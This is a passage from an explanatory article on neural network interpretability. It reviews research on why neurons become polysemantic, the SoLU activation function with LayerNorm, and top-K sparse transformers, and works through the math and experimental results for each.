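Column Wᵢ again stores feature i, and Wᵢₖ is the weight between that feature and neuron k. The model has no biases. The hidden layer has no activation function, so a "neuron" here is a hidden coordinate that can take negative values. Every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1.

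The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations. When only feature i is present, the hidden layer equals Wᵢ, so the total loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

Reconstruction is perfect if every Wᵢ has length 1 and no two of them have a positive overlap. Giving each feature its own neuron achieves this. So does putting two features on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1, because the output ReLU removes the negative readout. The penalty is λ per feature either way, so the two arrangements have the same loss, and which one appears depends on the course of training.

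Leaving out a constant factor, gradient descent changes Wᵢ at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces. The first, feature benefit, lengthens Wᵢ until its length is 1. The second, interference, separates features whose directions have a positive overlap. The third, regularization, comes from the L1 penalty and moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed.

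Interference is weak at first, since random directions in a wide layer overlap very little. Without it, the size of a single weight changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

Growth is proportional to a weight's size but shrinkage is constant, so weights above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow while smaller ones shrink. Once the length of Wᵢ settles near 1, this cutoff is roughly a weighted average of the sizes of the feature's remaining weights. As the small weights reach zero, the average and the cutoff both rise, until only one weight remains. This takes a training time of about 1/λ.

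The result is a winner-take-all dynamic. The neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it, and the same neuron can by chance also have the largest initial weight for an unrelated feature.

### How many neurons end up shared

For any two features, the probability that their largest initial weights are on the same neuron is 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, interference shrinks both, and at least one of the features loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes it, and both features can stay. Each pair therefore ends up sharing with a probability of about 1/(2m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

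n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of features on a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, as predicted, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every trained weight was either 0 or close to ±1, so it was easy to tell which neurons were shared.

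The estimate works even with 256 neurons, where three or more features will often start out on the same neuron. Another way of counting suggests why. Each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, which makes 2m places in total. If the n features end up in random places, with at most one in each, a place is filled with probability n/2m. Both places on a neuron are then filled with probability about (n/2m)², and multiplying by the m neurons gives an expected n²/4m shared neurons, the same as before.

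Removing this kind of sharing by adding neurons takes far more neurons than features. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when m is above n²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features. A proof about sparse autoencoders in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes a similar scale of at least n² units, which makes it very likely that each feature has a unit focused on it alone at the start of training. This is a sufficient condition, so fewer units might be enough.

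The estimate may not hold for real networks. The theory of how weights fall to zero is solid only when interference is ignored, and the argument that combines all three forces is informal. L1 penalties on activations are also uncommon in modern networks, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Perhaps most importantly, the shared neurons in the model depend on negative activations, which are impossible after a ReLU. The original post suggests that sharing could be harmless for other reasons, for example if two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is meant, but its experiments did not cover this case.

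### When features occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the same input. If features appeared independently and often enough, the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero with enough training.

Two features that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 cancel when both are present, giving a squared error of 2, as in the two-feature example of the previous section. If they occur together in a fraction q of inputs, sharing adds about 2q to the average loss. Sharing could still be worthwhile in that example because the alternative was to drop a feature. Here the alternative is to use a free neuron, so sharing is worse whenever q is above zero.

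Lecomte agreed that the result depends on the assumption, but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. If two independent features are each present in 1% of inputs, q is 0.01%, so there would be little pressure to separate them. Even if the loss would be lower with the features on different neurons, training might not separate them. By the time they share a neuron, the L1 penalty has removed their weights to the idle neurons, and it would shrink any small new ones. This makes Lecomte's expectation plausible, but the post has no experiment that varies how often features occur together. He agreed that one would be useful.

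The commenter also asked why the penalty was needed, given that the harmless kind of sharing does not increase the loss without it. Lecomte replied that the penalty gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. Without it, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but we could learn nothing about the individual neurons from this.

### Why sparse autoencoders mix features that occur together

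Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that features mix because they often occur together. In their simplified setting, each concept has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and an input is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the input with at most K active units, each of which can add one or more concepts to the reconstruction. The error is the number of concepts it misses plus the number it wrongly adds.

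An autoencoder with two units can reconstruct every combination of two concepts, A and B, by giving each concept its own unit, provided both units may be active at once. If only one may be active, this arrangement misses a concept whenever both are present. The autoencoder could instead have one unit that writes A and B together and another that writes only A. This misses B when B occurs without A, so mixing the concepts gives a lower error if A and B occur together more often than B occurs alone. There are enough units in both cases, so the only reason to mix is the limit on how many can be active.

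Mencattini and colleagues also consider a case with three concepts (A, B and C) but only two units. One unit represents C, and the other represents either B alone or both A and B. If both units may be active at once, the mixed unit is better when A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. If only one may be active, the mixed unit is better when A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A or C, so the tighter limit makes mixing better in more cases.

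The two theories give different answers mainly because the shared units serve different purposes. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, a shared neuron has to indicate which of two features is present, and the signals cancel if both are. A mixed unit in a sparse autoencoder represents two concepts in combination, so it can reconstruct both while using only one of the K active units, which is useful when K is small.

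The L1 penalty also discourages activity, but usually too weakly to have the same effect. Suppose two features in Lecomte and colleagues' model share a neuron with equal positive weights of 1/√2. An input with both features is reconstructed perfectly with an activation of √2, compared with a total of 2 for separate neurons, which reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ. But an input with only one of them has a squared error of 1/2. With λ = 0.01, sharing gives a lower loss than separate neurons only if each feature appears without the other in less than about 0.6% of its appearances, and two features that appear together so consistently could reasonably be called a single feature.

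The theory of sparse autoencoders depends on how often concepts occur together, which is different from their correlation. In the example with two concepts and one active unit, suppose A and B are independent and each is present in 60% of inputs. They occur together in 36% of inputs, more often than B occurs alone (24%), so mixing helps even though the correlation is zero. If each is present in 1% of inputs and they occur together in 0.4%, the correlation is about 0.4, but mixing doesn't help because B occurs alone more often (0.6%).

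Initialization also plays a different role. Mencattini and colleagues trained an autoencoder with three units, two of which could be active at once, on four concepts that were each present 20% of the time. The units were nearly monosemantic at the start, but training turned them into mixtures because this reduced the error, so a luckier initialization would not have prevented it. The researchers conclude that polysemanticity is a problem with the data. This seems somewhat too strong, since whoever trains the autoencoder also chooses its width and the limit on active units, and in the two-concept example, allowing a second active unit removes the reason to mix.

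There is little evidence so far that the theory describes real sparse autoencoders. It predicts that tighter limits on error and active units should lead to more polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues tested this on autoencoders trained on Gemma, a family of open language models, by comparing pairs in which one autoencoder did at least as well as the other on both error and sparsity. For one type of autoencoder, autointerpretation scores contradicted the prediction in 89% of pairs. The researchers took this as evidence that the scores don't measure polysemanticity. However, the theorem is about the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and trained ones may not be that good, so the mismatch could also mean that the prediction doesn't apply to them.

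A limit on active units can make features that occur together overlap, and so can weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. In the word-compression networks of Prieto and colleagues, the helpful overlaps between related words were more common when training included weight decay.

### Choosing between equally good solutions

If several solutions have the same loss, it may be possible to steer training towards the more legible ones. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this in networks whose hidden neurons have a bias and a ReLU. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained the networks to recover the features. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average. They then presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic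 if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for most of the features. The number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss levelled off, so the researchers tentatively concluded that the networks had settled in separate minima with no path of equal loss between them.

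For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the n²/4m estimate predicts 64 shared neurons, each with two features. Jermyn and colleagues unsurprisingly found a different pattern, because their hidden ReLU rules out sharing by opposite signs and their inputs usually contain several features at once, so sharing hurts performance more. The estimate is best treated as a result about one model, but both studies support the broader point that training can reach equally good solutions with different amounts of sharing.

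The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. The negative biases probably filter out weak interference, as in Elhage and colleagues' compression model. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. No neuron fired at first, which would normally stop training. They used weight decay to move the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, then turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a similar loss.

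The approach also worked when some features were much more common than others, and with GeLU after some adjustment. It was less reliable at computing absolute values, and for that task it also needed a high learning rate or slower decay. The more monosemantic networks had a lower loss on that task, so the solutions were no longer equally good.

A network that started with negative biases was about as monosemantic as the best one the researchers could train with an L1 penalty on activations. Weaker penalties left more neurons polysemantic, while penalties that were too strong made the network worse at its task. The benefit of an L1 penalty is consistent with Lecomte and colleagues' model, where the same kind of penalty makes most neurons easier to interpret by concentrating each feature on a single neuron. It also leads to incidental sharing there, because two features sometimes happen to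 end up on the same neuron.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons, about one per input (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Together these neurons computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Since they were useful, neither bad luck nor a shortage of neurons fully explains their polysemanticity.

### More neurons and more frequent features

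Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons, but levelled off once there were more neurons than features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising beyond that point, but their share of the layer peaked at about one neuron per feature. Longer training might have raised that share in the widest layers.

With negative initial biases, many neurons became monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features. These biases had no noticeable effect on the loss with 128 neurons or fewer, made it slightly worse with 256 to 512, and improved it with more than 512. Wider layers take more compute to run, and removing connections at random to reduce the compute made the loss substantially worse.

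Making features more frequent eventually made the neurons more polysemantic, which is the reverse of the pattern in the previous section. Monosemanticity was highest when an average input contained about 16 features, and by 128 features almost no monosemantic neurons remained. This is probably because the input had already been compressed. When 128 features are mixed into 64 numbers, a network can recover them only approximately, so a neuron for one feature receives a lot of interference from the others. Monosemanticity also fell when features were very rare, at least partly because the biases decayed before the network had learned the features. Slower decay reduced this problem.

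### Telling incidental sharing from forced sharing

Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether a network's final weights are enough to determine why its neurons are shared. A list of what each neuron responds to is not enough because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how many features the layer represents or whether their directions overlap. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some sharing is unavoidable, but particular neurons could still be shared by chance.

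The clearest evidence that sharing is avoidable would be a second network of the same size that reaches the same loss with fewer shared neurons, as in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments. Failing to find one would prove little, because training might have missed it. Comparing language models this way would also need care. Rare features barely affect the average loss, so two models could have almost the same loss while representing different numbers of features. In the toy networks with features of unequal frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had stopped visibly improving, probably because the networks were still learning rare features.

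Training networks of different widths would also help distinguish incidental sharing from sharing caused by a shortage of neurons. The number of incidentally shared neurons should halve each time the width doubles, whereas sharing caused by a shortage should mostly disappear once there are enough neurons. In practice, a wider network may use its extra neurons for features that the narrower one left out, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

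Saved copies of the network from early in training would provide more direct evidence. If sharing is incidental, each neuron should tend to end up with the features it responded to most strongly at the start. This would be easiest to check in the first layers, because the inputs to later layers change as earlier layers learn.

Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a way to undo incidental sharing. A researcher would duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy would specialize in one feature. In their model this should work only about half the time, because the noise would determine independently which copy each feature settles on. Success also wouldn't show that the sharing was incidental, because an extra neuron would relieve a shortage too. Overwriting an idle neuron with the copy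 would avoid this problem by keeping the layer the same width.

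## Experiment: an activation function designed for legible neurons

Jermyn and colleagues steered their toy networks towards legible solutions by adjusting the neurons' biases. In *Softmax Linear Units*, also from 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried something similar in language models of up to about 50 billion parameters by changing the activation function. They reported that many more neurons became legible with almost no loss in performance. But they also found signs that the models still used features that were not visible in the legible neurons, and they later lost confidence in the measure behind their main result.

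### How SoLU favours single neurons

GeLU, the activation function in many transformers of the time, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so neurons in the same layer do not affect one another. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

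The softmax factors are positive and add up to 1, so one neuron's factor can grow only if others shrink. For a layer of four neurons, the formula gives:

| Input | Softmax factors | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
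| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large inputs are 4 times the small ones, but the large outputs are about 80 times the small ones. The second and fourth inputs have the same length, but the one that lies along a single neuron keeps 95% of it, while the one spread over all four keeps only 25%. A feature therefore has more effect on the output if the network represents it with one neuron than if it spreads the same activity over several.

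An evenly spread vector shrinks to 1/n of its length in a layer of n neurons, so it shrinks more in wider layers. A single neuron also needs a larger input to stand out in a wider layer. If the other 3,999 neurons in a layer of 4,000 have inputs of 0, a neuron with an input of 4 keeps about 1% of its value, while a neuron with an input of 12 keeps about 98%.

### The cost in performance, and how LayerNorm removed it

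In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more legible, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. We would expect this if ordinary networks benefit from superposition and SoLU makes superposition harder.

Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each activation, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron. They trained matching pairs of models, one ordinary and one using SoLU with LayerNorm, at sizes from 1 to 64 layers. The SoLU models with LayerNorm always performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. These models did somewhat better on arithmetic, somewhat worse on trivia questions, and about the same on most other tests. Training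 them took less than 1% longer.

The researchers had hoped that LayerNorm would fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later concluded that at least part of the improvement probably came from undoing what SoLU was meant to do. For a vector y with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and leaving out the learned scale and shift,

LN(y) = (y − μ) / σ

Multiplying y by a positive number α multiplies both μ and σ by α, so α cancels:

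LN(αy) = (αy − αμ) / (ασ) = LN(y)

The softmax denominator, Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), is a single positive number that applies to the whole layer. It therefore cancels too:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The rest of the network behaves as if the activation function were x · exp(x), apart from the effect of a small constant that LayerNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax denominator affects only the values between SoLU and LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues interpreted as neuron activations.

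Neurons still compete after LayerNorm, because one very large activation increases the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides the others. But when no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm reverses the shrinking caused by SoLU. For example, SoLU turns the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is about a third as long, and LayerNorm turns this back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1).

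Now suppose that another feature adds 4 to the first neuron, so the input is (5, −1, 1, −1). SoLU gives roughly (4.89, 0, 0.02, 0), and LayerNorm turns this into (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The third and fourth neurons now differ by about 0.01, compared with 2 when the spread-out feature was alone, so that feature has almost disappeared.

### The blinded judgments

To compare legibility, three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with darker shading on tokens that activated it more. They spent 1–2 minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

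At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model with LayerNorm and 60 from the ordinary model. They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660.

| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

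The result for the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance. If we combine the four sizes and treat the neurons as independent samples, the difference of 25 percentage points is more than five times its standard error. At 64 layers, the difference of 9 points is about as large as its standard error, so SoLU may not have helped there at all. But the samples are too small to establish firmly that the benefit was lower than in the smaller models.

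Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which would be harder to recognize in two minutes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the proportion of interpretable neurons dropped so much between the smaller and larger SoLU models while barely changing in the ordinary models. They also suggested that SoLU might work differently in very deep networks.

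The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. This could mean that normalization was responsible for around half of the improvement at 16 layers, but with only 60 neurons, its score is not clearly different from either model's.

The judges also disagreed about the size of the benefit. One marked about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable and the other two marked about 40%, while all three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons. The stricter judge seemed less willing to ignore weak activations, so the benefit might be larger under a stricter definition. However, SoLU itself shrinks weak activations, which could make its neurons look more interpretable to this judge in particular. A 2022 forum post, *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, called for repeating the experiment with a larger sample.

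Some of the evidence did not depend on looking at top examples. In a one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to fire specifically on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Since the model has no later layers, they could calculate from the weights which output tokens the neuron makes more likely, ignoring the effects of normalization. It made fragments of mixed-case text more likely and common English words less likely, as we would expect from a base64 neuron. They also found it much easier to understand neurons in the first layer of larger SoLU models, where they had previously made almost no progress.

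### Weak activations after LayerNorm

If spread-out features pass through LayerNorm, a neuron that seems legible should respond to more unrelated inputs after LayerNorm than before it, mostly at low activations. Elhage and colleagues checked this by collecting examples from across each neuron's activation range. They found many more inconsistent examples after LayerNorm for neurons that had seemed interpretable, especially at weaker activations.

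Elhage and colleagues looked more closely at one neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when the words describe parts of the body. One of them checked whether about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm fit this description. Examples with weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after LayerNorm. The test was informal and the researcher was not blinded, but the group thought the effect was striking enough to be real.

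They suggested that SoLU models have two groups of features. Some features line up with neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. The others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present. This matches the four-neuron example above. It would also make the spread-out features especially easy to miss, because they would rarely appear among a neuron's top activations before LayerNorm, even if the network needed them to perform well.

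Neel Nanda proposed several further tests of this idea in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried some of them on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They first looked for activations that were small before LayerNorm but had a large effect on the loss when removed after it, and found no distinct group. They then looked at tokens where the layer was important but no single neuron dominated, and found no sign that LayerNorm amplified these more than other tokens.

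Bagiński and colleagues considered the question unresolved and warned that they had not checked their results carefully. The tests might also have missed the effect. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, removing any one of them may make little difference. The amplification test compared mean activations before and after LayerNorm, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so this comparison is a poor measure of how much LayerNorm amplifies the differences between neurons.

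### Legible neurons, or only legible peaks

SoLU may have made whole neurons more legible, or only their strongest firings. The judges saw only the strongest firings, so their blinded judgments fit both explanations.

The sharp drop in performance is some reason to think that SoLU without LayerNorm changed more than how the activations looked. But the blinded test included only SoLU models with LayerNorm, which had recovered the lost performance. The "left/right" neuron fit its description fairly well before LayerNorm but less well after it, and the next part of the network receives the activations after LayerNorm. To explain what the neuron contributes to the output, one would need to explain those activations too.

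Evidence from other networks suggests that weak activations matter. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which tests its explanations on vision models, shows that a neuron can have several roles that its top activations do not reveal. According to the paper's abstract, inputs that cause weaker activations are often very different from those that cause the strongest ones, and the highest activation range accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect. We do not know whether that share is similar in SoLU models.

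Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at high activation would usually have a single meaning overall. They later added a caveat to their paper, saying that further experiments had made them less optimistic, particularly about models designed so that large activations have a single meaning. They still thought that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly could reveal its main feature, but considered them a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have a single meaning.

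The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the original headline result. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU with LayerNorm made a neuron's strongest firings more likely to have a clear common theme. The evidence does not show that it made neurons legible across their full range of activations, and the results after LayerNorm suggest that many were not. A better test would compare SoLU and GeLU models on activations of all strengths, before and after LayerNorm. This would not require training new models, because Nanda's collection of small open models includes both types, with one to four layers.

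### Why its developers moved on

By 2023, researchers at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues developed SoLU, had largely given up on making language models monosemantic through their architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that even models with only one active neuron at a time had polysemantic neurons. A layer with only one active neuron can't combine several neurons to represent a feature, so it cannot use superposition.

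They explain this with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. A model has one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token correctly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for language models, is

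¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss because it provides more information about the next token overall. With squared error, it would have no advantage. The model that recognizes only A would have an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, for an average of 1/2. The model that groups A with B would have an error of 1/2 every time.

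Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which they train with squared error plus a penalty on activity. Their argument convincingly explains how polysemanticity can persist without superposition. But it shows only that some polysemantic solutions have a lower loss than monosemantic ones, so it does not rule out architectures that make neurons much more legible than usual.

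### What later researchers have made of SoLU

Some researchers used SoLU models because they expected the neurons to be easier to study. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which introduced an automatic method for describing neurons, tested it on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. A later review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes the choice of model as a limitation because few transformers use SoLU. It also notes that the method fails to explain more complex neurons in later layers.

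Some evidence suggests that SoLU changes what a model represents even when performance is similar. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another with a trained linear layer. Feeding a SoLU model's representations into a GeLU model increased the loss more than the reverse did, at every layer they tested. They suggest that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. This fits the idea that SoLU makes some features harder to represent, but the experiment measured the residual stream, not individual neurons, and used models with only three or four layers.

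Results from toy models are mixed. In *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, an informal set of experiments, SoLU produced less superposition than ReLU as features became rarer, but much more at low strength. A student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, found superposition of all features at every level of rarity it tested. However, it left the hidden layer linear and applied SoLU to the reconstructed outputs, which made the outputs compete with one another even though the task was to reproduce each feature separately. Its results therefore provide little evidence about SoLU on hidden neurons.

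Other work supports the idea that the activation function affects legibility. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reports that automatic explanations scored better in models with different activation functions. But a high score meant that an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, so the result has much the same weakness as the blinded judgments. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapts SoLU to small image models to try to reduce interference between features.

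A commenter on the 2022 forum post worried that selecting for models that look interpretable could favour ones whose real computation happens somewhere less visible. The SoLU results are a mild example, since ordinary training alone produced features that seemed to be hidden before LayerNorm and recoverable after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, takes these results as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one layer, for example by keeping most of its weights at zero. Korznikov and colleagues object that merely reducing activations can mask polysemantic neurons, so their Sparse Transformer sets all but a few activations to exactly zero.

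## Experiment: limiting how many neurons can fire

The Sparse Transformer sets weak activations to exactly zero, so later layers cannot recover any information from them. Mixture-of-experts models switch off whole groups of neurons at once. They are far larger and closer to the models people use, but the evidence about their neurons is less clear.

### The top-K rule

An MLP layer in the Sparse Transformer computes

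MLP(x) = V₂ · TopK(ReLU(V₁x))

V₁ holds the neurons' input weights, and V₂ holds the vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2, for example, it turns (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1) into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). The third neuron would have fired if the fourth neuron's activation had been below 0.4, so whether a neuron fires depends on the rest of the layer as well as on its own input.

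With K = 8, the layer's output for any token is a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. The network can't represent a feature through weak activity in hundreds of neurons, as the SoLU models may have done. It can still use one neuron for several features that rarely occur together, but this should be less useful when there are enough neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model had five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They combined seven MLP widths, doubling from 256 to 16,384 neurons, with five values of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and unlimited). All 35 models shared one random seed and one order of training data, which makes them easy to compare but doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

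### What a tighter limit costs

Width and K had nearly independent effects on the loss. Writing M for the number of neurons divided by 256, the researchers fitted

loss ≈ 1.696 / (M^0.038 · K^0.015)

Lowering K from 64 to 8 therefore multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. Offsetting this requires a layer 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide, though given the uncertainty in the two exponents, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3. The fit is also fairly rough for this purpose. For the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the effect of lowering K from 64 to 8.

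The factor of 2.3 compares two models that both have a limit. The factor is larger when the comparison is with an unlimited model. The model with 8,192 neurons and K = 8 needs eight times the width to reach about the same loss as an unlimited model with 1,024 neurons. Although only eight neurons contribute to the output, the layer still has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest.

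Many neurons in very wide layers also go almost unused. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five in a million tokens. Even so, at K = 8 and 16,384 neurons per layer, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. At half that width, 3.5% were dead, so the researchers used the narrower model for their other experiments. The wider model still had about 60% more live neurons.

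### How legible the neurons became

Korznikov and colleagues compared this model's neurons with those of three models that had no limit on how many neurons could fire. They used the balanced detection test described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| No limit, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
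| No limit, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Of the last two comparison models, the one with the same loss as the sparse model has fewer neurons, so comparing with it alone can't show whether width explains the difference. The one with the same width rules out that explanation, although it has a lower loss. The reported 43% gain over the loss-matched model is measured from a score of zero, but measured from chance, the sparse neurons scored about 3.5 times as high as that model's neurons.

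Some of the gain may come from removing weak activations rather than from making neurons more specialized. An ordinary neuron's weak activations often don't fit its description, and the top-K rule deletes them before anyone scores the neuron. Applying the same cutoff to the width-matched model, for scoring only, would show how much of the gain comes from this deletion. Even if much of it does, the result would be more meaningful than SoLU's, because the deleted activations have no effect on the Sparse Transformer's output.

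The researchers also examined 20 random neurons, four from each layer, at strong, medium and weak activations. They found a specific theme for each one, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. The neurons' densities varied a lot around the layer average of about 0.1%. One that fires on "made sure" was active on 0.01% of tokens, while one that fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object was active on 0.45%. The second neuron's theme is clear at its peak, in phrases such as "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its peak, it also fires on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which doesn't fit. The rule reduces inconsistent weak activations but doesn't eliminate them.

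### Circuits in the sparse model

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability when the researchers set all other neurons to zero. Some of the 11 fire on the words "for", "something" and "to", some track the character and his hunger, and later ones make "eat" more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

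These circuits are small, with a median of 12 neurons across 16 prompts, partly because of the limit. At most eight neurons per layer can fire on a token, or 40 across the five layers, so a ten-word prompt can activate at most about 400. The researchers give no circuit sizes for their ordinary models, so we can't tell how much smaller these circuits are.

Small circuits also left out other neurons that could produce the same prediction. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing those three from the full model still left 91% of it. With 20 neurons per circuit, removing the circuit left a median of 12% of the probability, but more than 20% for 5 of the 16 prompts.

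### Squeezing sparse neurons into a dense layer

The Sparse Transformer also lets researchers observe neurons becoming polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer's 8,192 sparse neurons. The imitation was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the output variance.

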